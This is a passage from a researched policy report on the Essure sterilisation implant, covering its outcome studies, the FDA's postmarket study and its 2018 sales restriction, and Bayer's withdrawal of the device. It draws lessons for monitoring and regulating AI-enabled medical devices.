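Essure's critics also doubted that it prevented pregnancy as well as its trials suggested. In the comparative study, it prevented pregnancy about as well as the alternative.

In New York, 1.2% of women with Essure and 1.1% of the comparison group had an unintended pregnancy within a year. The French figures after three years were 0.48% and 0.57%. Women who had skipped the confirmation test were more likely to become pregnant in the first year (0.28% against 0.16%). The French rates were lower partly because the women were older, averaging just over 41. Mao and colleagues also looked for prenatal tests to find pregnancies that never led to a hospital stay.

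Gariepy, Lewis and colleagues compared Essure with laparoscopic sterilisation using insurance claims from California's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. The results, which Rebecca Allen summarised for Relias Media, favoured Essure. Pregnancy rates were similar after one year, but by five years the adjusted rate was 24% lower with Essure. This was despite many Essure patients apparently missing the confirmation X-ray, since nearly half had no claim for one within a year. Overall, 4.74% of the Essure group and 5.57% of the laparoscopic group had claims for a pregnancy, several times the failure rate of about 1% that doctors usually quote for sterilisation.

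By contrast, another American study, by Perkins, Morgan and colleagues, found a slightly higher pregnancy rate with Essure-type sterilisation (2.4%) than with laparoscopy (2.0%) among some 70,000 women, according to MDedge's *Hysteroscopic vs Laparoscopic Sterilization Outcomes*. They also found less pelvic pain but more menstrual problems after the hysteroscopic procedure. At a Birmingham hospital in England, Antoun (2017) found similar pregnancy rates for the two procedures but more reoperations after the hysteroscopic one.

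The manufacturers paid for some of this research. *Comparing options for females seeking permanent contraception in high resource countries* (Gormley, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) lists an earlier French study whose expenses Conceptus covered and a cost comparison that Bayer supported. The French study found pregnancy rates of 0.36% and 0.46%, close to those that the French regulator's staff later reported, so the funding does not appear to have distorted that result. Gormley and colleagues judged the evidence on effectiveness inconclusive. All 24 studies in their synthesis were observational, so none had randomly assigned women to one procedure or the other.

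### The study the FDA ordered

Records can show operations and pregnancies, but researchers have to ask women about their pain. Doing so was a main purpose of the section 522 study, a type of study that the FDA orders a manufacturer to conduct on a marketed device. According to an FDA review of the study, the advisory panel had recommended collecting more data. The agency issued the order on 29 February 2016.

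Bayer was to recruit women who had already chosen Essure or laparoscopic sterilisation and compare how the two groups fared. The study was not randomised, and the women and their doctors knew which procedure each woman had received. MedTech Dive reported that the original aim was to recruit 1,400 women for each group.

Bayer's *36-Month Interim Postmarket Surveillance Report* (2019) shows how slowly the study started. The FDA approved the plan six months after the order, and recruitment began eight months after the approval, on 3 May 2017. Bayer contacted about 8,774 clinics and hospitals. Only 421 returned the first questionnaire, 90 got approval to take part, 67 opened for recruitment and 60 enrolled at least one participant.

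Meanwhile, fewer and fewer women were getting Essure. Its label had carried a boxed warning since late 2016, before the first woman enrolled. The FDA restricted sales in April 2018, and that July, less than 15 months into recruitment, Bayer announced that it would stop selling the device. At the FDA's request, Bayer then tracked monthly enrolment against Essure sales. In December 2018 the agency accepted a smaller study and extended follow-up from three years to five.

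Enrolment closed at the end of 2019 with 340 women in the Essure group (24% of its target) and 788 in the laparoscopic group (56%). These figures overstate participation because Bayer counted a woman as enrolled once she signed the consent form. MDedge's *FDA updates info on postmarketing surveillance study of Essure* gives results for only 280 attempted Essure placements, of which 265 succeeded.

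### Pain, bleeding and surgery

The FDA published interim results while the study continued. MDedge reported the 2020 figures and MedTech Dive those for 2023.

| Outcome | Essure, 2020 | Laparoscopic, 2020 | Essure, 2023 | Laparoscopic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lower abdominal or pelvic pain | 9.1% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Abnormal uterine bleeding | 16.3% | 10.2% | 21.6% | 20.8% |
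| Gynaecological surgery | 19.7% | 3.0% | 23.9% | 7.6% |

In 2020, pain was twice as common with Essure as in the comparison group. By 2023 the gap was still about four percentage points, but pain had become more common in both groups, so the ratio had fallen to 1.4.

The results suggest that women with Essure had more pain, but they are not conclusive. With about 280 women in one group and 710 in the other, a rough calculation puts the 2023 difference between half a percentage point in Essure's favour and nine points against it. With 1,400 women in each group, the same percentages would have given a range of about two to seven points against Essure, so the full study could probably have settled the question. Pain was among the main complaints of women with Essure.

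The gap in bleeding shrank from six percentage points to less than one. Essure may have caused bleeding earlier without making it more common in the long run, or the early difference may have been partly due to chance. If the FDA had stopped the study after the 2020 analysis, the result on bleeding would have been misleading.

Only the difference in surgery is too large to be due to chance. Most of it came from endometrial ablations (operations that destroy the lining of the womb, usually to treat heavy bleeding) and removals of the device. Only women with Essure could have it removed, and lawsuits and news reports may have led some of them to request it, so the surgery figures are weaker evidence that the coils made women ill. But an operation has risks whatever prompted it, and a woman choosing between the two procedures would want to know that nearly a quarter of Essure patients had further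 surgery.

Bayer said that it was too early to draw conclusions from the first interim results, and that large observational studies consistently showed a safety profile similar to that of tubal ligation (Medical Xpress, 2020). The later bleeding results showed that its caution was fair. Its claim about safety was true of autoimmune disease and pregnancy, but not of reoperations.

Many women left the study early. In October 2022 the FDA changed the study's status to "Progress Inadequate" because researchers were losing touch with more women in both groups. Bayer took steps to keep participants, and a year later the status was back to "ongoing", but by then the share who had discontinued had risen from a third to half. Suppose 14% of the women who stay have chronic pain. If the rate among the half who left is 5%, the rate among all participants is about 10%, and if it is 25%, the overall rate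 is about 20%. Statistical adjustment cannot determine which is right without information about the women who left.

The final results were due in 2025. A copy of the trial registry's entry, *Study to Assess Outcomes in Women*, gives a completion date of 30 December 2024 but still showed no results in May 2026. It puts enrolment at 990, perhaps because it excludes women who consented but never had a procedure. The FDA's log of its work on Essure ends in March 2025 and does not mention final results either. The interim figures from 2023 are still the latest public results, more than ten years after the order.

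### How many women had the device removed

A separate post-approval study of 620 women provides the longest follow-up on removals. The FDA reports that by the final analysis in November 2023, the estimated chance of removal within ten years was 19.5% overall, 20.9% for women in the United States and 17.6% elsewhere. Removals continued year after year. Citeline's *Essure-Related Complications Still A Problem, Latest FDA Data Show* gives earlier estimates of 15.5% at seven years and 17.8% at eight.

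The 19.5% includes removals for any reason, such as a patient's request or a hysterectomy for another problem, so it is an upper limit on removals due to complications. The study was not originally designed to collect this information, and it had no comparison group. In the section 522 study, the removal rate was 15.7% for all Essure patients but 12.3% for those whose test showed they could rely on the device, so some removals followed a failed procedure rather than a later illness.

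### A study that ran out of patients

The FDA announced the study and the boxed warning on the same day. The study needed new patients who chose Essure, but an effective warning would lead fewer women to choose it. The FDA could not reasonably have held back the warning to help recruitment, so to avoid this conflict it would have had to start the study earlier. In New York alone, 1,231 women had the procedure in 2013, nearly as many as the FDA later wanted for the Essure group nationwide.

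A collapse in sales matters much less to research based on records. Women who received Essure in 2010 still had a history in the French database in 2018. The FDA could have used such data to study surgery and diagnosed illness, and interviewed women only about pain, since interviews are slow and expensive.

Delays are also common in other studies that the FDA requires. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, analysed FDA data and found hundreds of such studies behind schedule.

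### Comparisons that software makes possible

Researchers cannot observe how a woman who had Essure would have fared after laparoscopic sterilisation, but they can run two versions of an AI image reader on the same scan.

Suppose a hospital suspects an update has made its cancer detector worse. It takes stored scans from 200 patients who turned out to have cancer and runs them through the old and new versions. The figures are invented.

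| | New version finds the cancer | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the cancer | 155 | 15 |
| Old version misses it | 3 | 27 |

The old version found 170 cancers (85%) and the new one found 158 (79%). Fifteen cancers were found only by the old version and three only by the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the hospital had instead tested them on two different groups of 200 patients, a gap of at least six points would have arisen by chance about 12% of the time. Using the same scans therefore gives a clear result where separate groups would have been inconclusive, and the hospital does not have to wait for new patients.

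The method is biased toward the old version if doctors relied on it, because they may never have found a cancer that it missed. The hospital's records would then count that patient as healthy, and the old version would look more accurate than it was. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital would have to run each case several times and count how often the answer is wrong.

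Running a tool silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, avoids some of the bias because the tool cannot influence which tests or treatments they order. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. A silent run shows how accurate a tool is on a hospital's current patients, but not whether clinicians act sensibly on its advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study in which 457 clinicians saw advice from a deliberately biased model. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce the loss.

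Hospitals can test whether a tool helps or harms patients by using it in some months and not in others, with the order chosen at random for each hospital. Researchers then compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool. Because each hospital is compared with itself, it matters less that some treat sicker patients than others.

Assigning each site permanently to one group would be simpler but would require far more patients. People treated at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient there adds less information. If m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites, the effective number of patients is

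total patients / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 20 sites, 500 patients at each and ρ = 0.01, the 10,000 patients provide only as much information as about 1,670 independent ones. Switching the tool on and off within each site recovers much of the loss. This works badly if clinicians learn from the tool and keep practising differently after it goes off, and it requires a hospital to turn off a tool that may be saving lives. But if nobody knows whether the tool is safe, turning it off for some months is no less defensible than leaving it on.

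| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases through two versions | Has an update changed the tool's accuracy? | Says nothing about clinicians, and old records may favour the old version |
| Silent running | How accurate is the tool on current patients? | Cannot show the effect on care |
| Random switching | Do patients fare better or worse with the tool? | Slow, and needs many patients to detect rare harms |

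All three designs can fail for the same reason as the Essure study if they start too late. A stored-case test does not depend on patients choosing the tool, but the hospital still needs the inputs and a working copy of the model. A supplier that runs the software on its own servers can replace the suspect version overnight, and one that leaves the market may make every version unavailable. Hospitals could guard against this with contracts that require suppliers to keep old versions working for a set number of years.

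### Harmful advice and patient outcomes in Kenya

The Kenyan primary-care studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise show why the choice between these designs matters. The review found harmful advice from the language model in 7.8% of encounters. The later trial randomised groups instead of individual patients and found no significant difference in treatment failure.

Clinicians probably caught some of the 115 harmful recommendations, since 48 did not appear in the final notes. The model also fully mitigated a pre-existing risk in 118 encounters (8.0%). A trial measures the net effect, so these benefits may have cancelled out the harms. The French Essure data show a similar trade-off, with fewer injuries during the procedure but more operations in the following year. A single score for "complications" would have hidden this difference.

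The harmful advice could have hurt patients without the trial detecting it. If half of the 9,691 patients saw a clinician who used the tool, and harmful advice entered the notes in 4.6% of encounters, as it did in the review, about 220 patients would have had such advice in their notes. If one in ten of them suffered a treatment failure as a result, the failure rate in the tool group would rise by about half a percentage point. With a normal failure rate of 5%, chance could produce a gap of nearly one point in a trial of this size, and randomising groups rather than individual patients would widen that margin. The 14 days of follow-up were also too short to reveal a missed cancer.

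The trial is a good reason not to withdraw the tool, because the clinics' patients were not clearly worse off with it. Developers still have good reason to fix it, since they can look for a pattern in the 115 harmful recommendations the review found and test whether a new version still makes them.

### The Paragon proposal and the FDA's resources

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to monitor AI-enabled devices after they are sold. Coleman is a research fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health. They note that the FDA can already order manufacturers to collect data under section 522 but has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency cannot oversee marketed AI on its own.

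The proposed monitoring would focus on devices that combine a medium or high risk of harm with unpredictability, meaning that identical inputs can produce different outputs, either immediately or after some time. Devices that change as they take in new data would periodically repeat the tests they passed before sale, less often if the results stay stable. Devices that vary by design, such as language models, would be monitored in use, including for errors that hurt nobody. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary figures in a shared registry, which would alert the FDA, the manufacturer and the other hospitals to problems.

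The registry is the most valuable part of the plan. It could supply the number of uses, which MAUDE lacks, and would make it easy to identify a hospital whose error rate was three times the average. It would also keep working if the FDA had no staff to spare. Reusing the manufacturer's test data keeps costs down, which matters to small hospitals that cannot afford data scientists.

But unpredictability is a poor test of which devices need watching. A model can give the same answer to the same input every time and still be wrong about a particular hospital's patients. Researchers faulted Epic's first sepsis model for its definition of sepsis, not for inconsistency. Repeating the premarket tests would not have exposed that fault. Those tests show whether the software has changed, and a fixed model will keep passing them even if its patients change. Coleman and Pencina leave room for further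 tests with hospitals' own data, but for a high-risk tool such tests should be the minimum.

Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because early detection of faults reduces their legal liability. But a company could also conclude that a registry of its product's errors would help the patients who sue it. Acclarent resisted even a request to answer questions under oath before a lawsuit. The firms with the most worrying products would have the most reason to stay out, and their absence would make the products in the registry look better than the market as a whole.

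The proposal is also untested. The next steps are to find partners and run pilots, which should include some hospitals that do not use the tool. A registry that includes only hospitals using the tool can show that one site does worse than another, but if the tool harms patients equally everywhere, no site will stand out. Hospitals that adopt the tool later could provide the missing comparison with little extra work if they start reporting their patients' outcomes before they switch it on.

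## Choosing among the regulator's powers

The FDA restricted sales of Essure in April 2018, eleven months after the first woman joined the comparative study and more than two years before the study's first results. It could act that early because it did not have to prove that the coils caused pain. Each of the agency's powers has its own legal test, and several require much less than proof of harm.

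### From a warning to a ban

The device law gives these powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the FDA uses them on the Secretary's behalf. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest and gives the sections of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that grant the main ones.

| Power | What the FDA must find | Procedure | Available for 510(k) devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
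| Safety communication | No fixed test for an ordinary advisory | The FDA publishes it | Yes |
| Labelling change, including a boxed warning | The label is misleading or lacks adequate warnings | Approval of a change to a PMA, or enforcement against a misbranded device | Yes |
| Ordered notification, 518(a) | Unreasonable risk of substantial harm, and no more practicable remedy | Consultation with those who must give notice, then an order | Yes |
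| Ordered study, 522 | Failure of a Class II or III device would probably have serious health consequences, or the device meets another criterion, such as implantation for over a year | Order | Yes |
| Sales restriction, 515(d)(1)(B)(ii) and 520(e) | No reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without it | Condition in a PMA approval order, or a regulation | By regulation only |
| Repair, replacement or refund, 518(b) | Unreasonable risk, apparently from poor design or manufacture, that a notice alone would not remove | Informal hearing, then a plan from the company | Yes |
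| Mandatory recall, 518(e) | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Immediate order to stop distribution and use, hearing within ten days, then possible recall | Yes |
| Suspension of approval, 515(e)(3) | Reasonable probability that further distribution would cause serious harm or death | Opportunity for a hearing, then an order | No |
| Withdrawal of approval, 515(e)(1) | Any of seven grounds | Notice, opportunity for a hearing, and expert advice where appropriate | No |
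| Ban, 516 | Substantial deception, or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury | Regulation | Yes |

The FDA can use a stronger power without first trying a weaker one. A device whose label lacks adequate warnings is legally misbranded, and its maker may not ship it, so a labelling demand has considerable force. In an emergency, the recall power is the quickest of the strong ones because the FDA can issue an order before holding a hearing. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, that order requires the company to stop distribution immediately and tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using the device. The FDA can expand the order into a recall only after offering the company a hearing, and it cannot require a recall from individuals. A recall of Essure would therefore have removed unused devices from clinics, but not the coils that women already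 had.

Withdrawal does not always require proof of harm either. Under section 515(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can find that a device is unsafe or ineffective when people use it as the label directs, or that, in light of new information, nobody has adequately shown it to be safe or effective. On the second ground, missing evidence counts against the manufacturer. Other grounds include an untrue statement of a material fact in the application and a failure to keep required records. The FDA must withdraw approval once it makes any of these findings, but the section sets no deadline for deciding whether to make one. After a withdrawal, the company has 30 days to seek review.

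The FDA can ban a device whichever route it took to market. Under the U.S. Code's *Banned devices*, the risk only has to concern "one or more intended uses". Congress added those words in 2022 and, according to a note in the U.S. Code, also provided that a device is not legally marketed for a use the FDA has banned, so doctors lose their usual freedom to use it that way. This could suit software with several functions, since the FDA could ban one and leave the rest on sale. If a label change would remove the risk, the agency must first give the manufacturer a chance to make it. The U.S. Code allows a proposed ban to take effect on publication if the device poses an unreasonable, direct and substantial danger to health.

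### The checklist of 2016

The April 2018 order gave legal force to a checklist that was already part of Essure's label. The FDA's *Labeling for Permanent Hysteroscopically-Placed Tubal Implants Intended for Sterilization* (2016) contains a model version. The patient initialled each of five groups of statements, which covered other birth control options, the conditions for relying on Essure, the risk of pregnancy, the procedure and the long-term risks.

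The model checklist gave figures where studies had supplied them. Up to 30% of procedures caused cramping, for example, and perforation rates ranged from 1% to 4%. It stated that no reliable test could predict an allergic reaction, and that nobody had established whether the headaches, fatigue, hair loss and depression women had reported were related to the coils. The woman also acknowledged that removal would require surgery, possibly a hysterectomy, and that her insurer might not pay for it.

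The doctor and the patient then both signed. In the FDA's wording, the doctor confirmed having discussed the risks and alternatives, and agreed that if the device had to come out, they would either remove it or refer the woman to someone willing and able to do so. Bayer's approved version was not identical to the FDA's model (Mezher, 2016, *FDA Approves New Labeling for Essure, Closes Trade Complaint Against Bayer*). The same revision changed the description of Essure given to patients from "non-surgical" to "minimally invasive".

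The FDA received more than 1,300 comments on its draft, most of them from patients and their advocates, many of whom wanted Essure off the market. Doctors' groups thought the draft went too far. Mezher (2016) reports in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Boxed Warning, Patient Decision Checklist for Essure Devices* that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists asked the FDA to abandon the checklist and either limit the boxed warning to clinical data or drop it. The College considered much of the material anecdotal, which was fair for hair loss and fatigue but not for perforation, which the trials had found. Listing a symptom and noting the uncertainty is also better than leaving it out, because a woman who later develops the symptom will at least know that others have reported it.

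In practice, a doctor could ignore the checklist and still buy the device, because the FDA only encouraged manufacturers to make a plan for checking that doctors handed it out and signed it.

### What the 2018 order added

The FDA (2018) limited the sale and distribution of Essure to providers and facilities that gave patients the required information. The doctor had to go through the checklist with the patient and sign it. The patient had to be given the chance to sign, but could apparently decline and still receive the implant. Labels and advertisements had to mention the restriction, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory noted in *FDA Announces “Unique” Restriction on Approved Medical Device*.

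Bayer had to apply the restriction immediately and make sure that providers complied. The FDA said it would review and monitor the company's plan, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The eCFR's *Postapproval requirements* also make failure to meet such a condition a ground for withdrawing approval. The FDA could therefore have moved to withdraw Essure's approval by showing that Bayer was supplying clinics that skipped the checklist, which would have been much simpler than showing that the device was unsafe.

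The order required Bayer, the manufacturer, to enforce the restrictions on its own customers. Bayer could refuse to supply a clinic, but it was not present at the consultation, and a signed form does not show how long the conversation lasted. Outsiders could not judge the arrangements either because, as AGG pointed out, the full details of Bayer's plan were not public.

The FDA described the order as a "unique type of restriction". The device law expressly allows the agency to limit a device to sale or use on the authority of a licensed practitioner. This order made supply conditional on what the practitioner told the patient. AGG compared it to the risk management programmes that the FDA requires for some drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Approval with restrictions to assure safe use*, the agency can limit certain drugs to doctors or facilities with special training, or allow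 distribution only if doctors carry out specified medical procedures.

The legal mechanism matters for the comparison with AI. The statute allows the FDA to restrict sales in an order approving a device, but Essure had been approved since 2002, and the rule mentions only regulations as a way to add conditions after approval. The FDA seems to have avoided this problem by using a new application from Bayer. Manufacturers file a supplement when they want to make a significant change to an approved device, and the FDA approves each supplement separately. A copy of the agency's record, *P020014 S051*, shows that it received a labelling supplement for Essure on 4 April 2018 and approved it on 9 April, the day it restricted sales. The supplement gave the checklist a longer title that included the words "Acceptance of Risk".

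According to *P020014 S046*, the 2016 labelling change took 180 days from receipt to approval. The 2018 restriction took five, so the FDA and Bayer had probably settled the terms beforehand. If Bayer had refused to file, the FDA would probably have had to write a regulation or start proceedings to withdraw approval. The FDA therefore seems to have obtained the restriction through the threat of stronger action rather than by imposing it.

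### Why the FDA did not go further

The FDA said it acted because some women were still not learning about the risks before they got the implant, despite the boxed warning and the checklist. It did not find that Essure had failed its approval standard. A month earlier, Scott Gottlieb, then the commissioner, had said the device might still be appropriate for some women.

The FDA may restrict a device only if there cannot otherwise be reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and the agency said the new requirements for Essure were needed to provide that assurance. In effect, its position was that Essure met the standard if doctors counselled their patients properly and might not if they didn't. Bayer did not mention this condition when it replied that the product's benefit-risk profile "has not changed and remains positive" (Mulero, 2018, *FDA Invokes Authority to Issue ‘Unique Type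 of Restriction’ on Essure*).

Better information can reduce harm only by changing who chooses the device. A woman who is unsure about ending her fertility, or who worries about nickel, can decide against Essure. For a woman who goes ahead, the coils are just as likely to perforate a tube as before. Much of the possible reduction had also happened before the restriction. US sales had fallen by about 70% since the FDA ordered the study and then the boxed warning, although lawsuits and publicity may explain part of the fall. The restriction had been in force for only 102 days when Bayer announced that it would stop selling Essure, which was too short a time to learn whether it had changed what doctors said or what women chose.

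### The argument over withdrawal

Many of the women who met Gottlieb in February 2018 wanted Essure recalled rather than a better form. By the end of 2017 the FDA had received nearly 27,000 reports about the device, and another method of sterilisation was available. The FDA acknowledged that its earlier warnings had not reached everyone, so another attempt to inform patients could reasonably look like repeating a measure that had failed.

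The February 2015 petition had argued instead that the trial data behind the approval were unsound. The FDA handled it as a trade complaint, an allegation that a company has broken the rules. It inspected Bayer and re-evaluated the available case report forms, on which the trial investigators had recorded women's answers. According to the FDA, the petition alleged, among other things, that the forms contained discrepancies between the pain a woman reported and how comfortable she said she was wearing the device. If the agency had found an untrue statement of a material fact, it would have had to withdraw approval. It made no such finding, and Mezher reports that it closed the complaint in November 2016, when it approved the new label.

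The ground based on new information gave critics a better legal argument. The original trials had no comparison group, the New York study had since found far more reoperations with Essure, and the FDA had ordered a new study because important questions about pain remained open. A critic could accept that nobody had proved the coils caused chronic pain and still argue that reasonable assurance of safety was now lacking. On this view, Bayer should have had to produce the evidence before selling more implants.

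The evidence available in 2018 did not all support withdrawal. The French data were reassuring about autoimmune disease and suggested that most of the early reoperations were second attempts at sterilisation. Bayer could have contested a withdrawal at a hearing, and the FDA would have had to defend it with a study that was far from complete. On the day it restricted Essure, the agency was still trying to rescue that study and said it would make Bayer add more sites to make up for falling sales.

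Essure was the only permanent method for women that required no incision. Women whose earlier abdominal operations or heart disease made laparoscopy dangerous therefore had an interest in keeping it on the market. Because this argument does not extend to every woman who might choose Essure, the FDA could have considered limiting sales to patients with a medical reason to avoid laparoscopy. That would have spared most women the risk, but it would also have overruled those who understood the risk and still preferred Essure.

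The FDA's decision in April 2018 seems defensible on the evidence of the time, but its choice in 2016 is harder to defend. It also approved a supplement in November 2016, and could probably have made the checklist a condition of sale then. Instead it trusted doctors to use the checklist and learned 17 months later that some had not.

### The gap for 510(k) devices

The FDA could not issue an order like this for most AI-enabled devices. Section 520(e), set out in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, lets the agency restrict a device "by regulation". The agency can impose restrictions by order only in an order approving a PMA, and very few AI-enabled devices have one. To limit who buys a device cleared through 510(k) or how they use it, the FDA must write a regulation.

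To restrict a device by regulation, the FDA has to publish a proposal, accept comments for at least 60 days and then issue a final rule, which can take years. In December 2015 it proposed such a regulation for sunlamps, including tanning beds, which reach the market through 510(k). The rule would have barred people under 18 and required adults to sign a statement about the risks, much as the Essure checklist did. It was still not final in April 2018, when the FDA took five days to approve the Essure supplement.

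If the FDA concluded that surgeons should use the AI functions of the TruDi Navigation System only after training in their limits, it could immediately publish a warning. If it also found a reasonable probability of serious harm, it could order the company to stop distribution. But it has no quick way to make the training a condition of sale. Apart from the powers that concern a PMA, the mildest and strongest powers in the table all apply to 510(k) devices. What is missing is an intermediate power like the one used to restrict Essure. Without it, the FDA may wait longer than it should, or ask the company to adopt the condition voluntarily. A company facing a possible recall might well agree, but if it broke its promise, the FDA could not respond as it could to a breach of Essure's conditions.

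Cancelling the clearance is not a simple alternative. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the FDA could not just rescind its clearance of a knee implant after deciding that the clearance had been a mistake. The agency should have used the procedure for reclassifying a device, which requires a public proposal and comments. If the FDA moved a type of AI into Class III, it could require premarket approval and then attach conditions to each approval by order. That would burden every product of the type, including sound ones. For a type already on sale, the U.S. Code also requires a proposed order, an expert panel meeting and public comments before the FDA can require premarket approval.

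The FDA has a better opportunity when it first authorises a new type of device by the De Novo route. It then sets "special controls", which later devices of the same type must also meet to get 510(k) clearance. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Steerable Cardiac Ablation Catheter* covers a remote-control system for steering heart catheters, and lists training among the measures against device failures that could injure a patient. The agency could likewise require the maker of a new kind of AI to supply a local testing kit and keep logs.

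Such controls bind the manufacturer, but it is less clear that they could stop it from selling to a hospital that never runs the test. The FDA can also write a formal performance standard that restricts sales, but the U.S. Code lets it do so only as far as a section 520(e) regulation could. The opportunity to create new controls also passes quickly. UpDoc, the insulin assistant, entered an existing category, so the FDA did not create a new set for it.

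### Conditions that would suit AI

If the FDA did write a regulation, it could restrict sales of a high-risk tool to sites that test it on their own patients, log its outputs and train its users. Each condition addresses a weakness that the earlier evidence revealed.

| Condition of sale | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on local patients before clinicians see its output | Accuracy varies between hospitals | Small hospitals have few cases |
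| Log the version, inputs and output for every use | Nobody can reconstruct an error or count uses | Storage and patient privacy |
| Train users in known errors and excluded patients | Clinicians over-rely on the tool or misread it | Training may not change behaviour |

Section 520(e) limits such conditions. The FDA may restrict a device to people with particular training, or to certain facilities, only if it determines that safe and effective use requires this. It also may not exclude doctors solely because they lack certification from a recognised specialty board. The FDA therefore could not restrict an image reader to board-certified radiologists, but it might be able to require all users to complete a course on the device if it justified the requirement.

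The case for local tests is fairly strong, because Epic's first sepsis model performed unevenly across hospitals. But a small hospital may have too few patients for a useful test. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 60% of cases. To measure that rate to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 90 patients with sepsis, and to within five points, about 370. A hospital that treats 150 such patients a year would need seven months of records for the rough estimate and two and a half years for the better one. A strict condition could exclude the small and rural hospitals with the fewest specialists, where a good tool might help most. The FDA could let similar hospitals pool their results and require each one to run a short silent trial to catch gross failures, such as a missing data feed.

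Training is the weakest of the three conditions. It can teach a nurse that an alarm does not work for women in labour, but it is much less likely to correct automation bias, because explanations did little to help clinicians who saw a biased model's advice. Logging does not prevent harm directly, but it is comparatively cheap and makes every later investigation easier. If the FDA could get only one condition from a reluctant manufacturer, local testing would protect patients soonest, but a log of every use would be the easiest to enforce.

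Enforcement would be easier for software than it was for Essure in one respect. Bayer had to rely on clinics to use the form, whereas a software supplier can withhold an activation key until a hospital uploads its test results, and can switch off the tool if the logs stop. The supplier would still have a reason to be lenient, because each site that fails the test is a lost sale, so the FDA or an independent body would need to see the failures as well as the passes. A test result applies only to the version the hospital tested, so the condition would have to specify which updates require a new test.

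### Why a patient checklist suits an implant

A woman considering Essure made one decision, in advance, about her own body, and could take weeks to compare the alternatives. She received the checklist while the information could still change what happened. The Hospitalist reported that the counselling would add just a few minutes to the visit.

Few of these conditions hold for an image reader or a sepsis alarm. The hospital chooses the tool, often years before the patient arrives, and the program may run on every scan or record without anyone deciding to use it for that patient. A patient with suspected sepsis may be too ill to read a form. A patient who is well enough may have no practical way to refuse, or may refuse a program that would have caught her cancer. Five minutes of counselling for each of a million scans would also take more than 83,000 hours, a year's work for more than 40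 people. Hospitals would soon include the form among those that patients sign at admission, and almost nobody would learn anything from it.

Hospitals should still tell patients that they use AI, mainly so that patients or their families can connect a later harm with the tool and report it. A notice on the scan report would be enough, with no signature required. A checklist makes more sense where the patient has a choice. For example, someone starting on UpDoc could initial a statement that the assistant may misunderstand what she says about her insulin, and a patient planning sinus surgery could ask her surgeon to operate without the AI functions.

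For tools that work in the background, the person who decides to install them should sign the form. Before a hospital switched on a sepsis alarm, its chief medical officer could acknowledge in writing the share of cases it is expected to miss, the number of false alarms per true one, and the patient groups in which it has not been tested. The form would name the person responsible for monitoring the results and switching the alarm off. Essure's history suggests that the regulator should make such a form a condition of sale from the start and check that it has been read.

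## Taking a product off the market

When the FDA restricted Essure in April 2018, the United States was the only country where Bayer still sold it. The company had withdrawn the device from every other market the year before, citing commercial reasons then too.

### How Essure left the rest of the world

Brazil's regulator suspended sales of Essure in February 2017 over safety concerns, according to Medical Technology's *With only the US market left, can Bayer's Essure device survive?*. On 31 May, Bayer told the Australian regulator that it planned to stop selling the device in 18 countries, including Australia, Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom. *The "Essure" implantable contraceptive device representative action* (Madden and Lynch, 2025), an article about a later Australian lawsuit, lists all 18 countries.

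A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a device in the European Union, and an independent certifier has to renew it periodically. On 3 August 2017, while Essure's renewal was under way, the Irish certifier NSAI suspended the mark for 90 days. The French regulator, ANSM, told Bayer to recall its stock from French customers. In New Zealand, the supplier began recalling unimplanted units that September because of the European suspension, according to the regulator Medsafe. On 18 September, Bayer announced that it would stop sales everywhere except the United States. It also decided not to seek renewal of the CE mark, Medical Xpress (2017) reported.

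In *Information suite à l'arrêt de la commercialisation en France* (2017), published the same day, the French regulator ANSM told women that Essure's benefits still outweighed its risks. It based this on an expert review and on the French study of more than 100,000 women. The recall was a precaution while the certificate was suspended, and ANSM did not think the device had become more dangerous.

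Bayer attributed its decision to falling demand, particularly in France after the suspension, according to BioSpace's *Bayer Stops Essure Implant Sales Outside of the U.S*. But Bayer was not allowed to sell Essure in France during the suspension, so part of that drop came from the ban on sales. France was the second-largest market, with about 25,000 procedures in 2016.

A CE mark expires unless renewed, whereas FDA clearances and approvals do not expire. In Europe, a device can therefore go off sale because a question about it remains unanswered, even if no regulator has proved harm. In the United States, it can stay on sale until the FDA acts or the manufacturer withdraws it.

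### Why Bayer ended US sales

In September 2017 a Bayer spokesperson told Type Investigations (2017) that there was still demand for Essure in the United States, despite what she called inaccurate and biased reporting. Ten months later the company announced that the business was no longer sustainable. Bayer attributed the fall in sales to fewer women wanting permanent contraception, more choosing long-acting reversible methods, and publicity about the device that it described as misleading. It gave no figures and did not list the FDA's warning, the sales restriction or the lawsuits among the causes.

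News coverage gave other explanations for Bayer's decision to stop selling Essure. The New York Times, as summarised in KFF Health News' *Bayer To Stop Selling Essure Birth-Control Implant*, described the company as giving in to a long campaign. Bloomberg News' *Bayer to Stop Selling Contraceptive Implant Essure After Threats by FDA* (2018) linked the decision to the civil and criminal penalties the FDA had mentioned in April. Those penalties are a weak explanation, because Bayer faced them only if it broke the terms of the restriction.

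The table sets out the evidence for each possible cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
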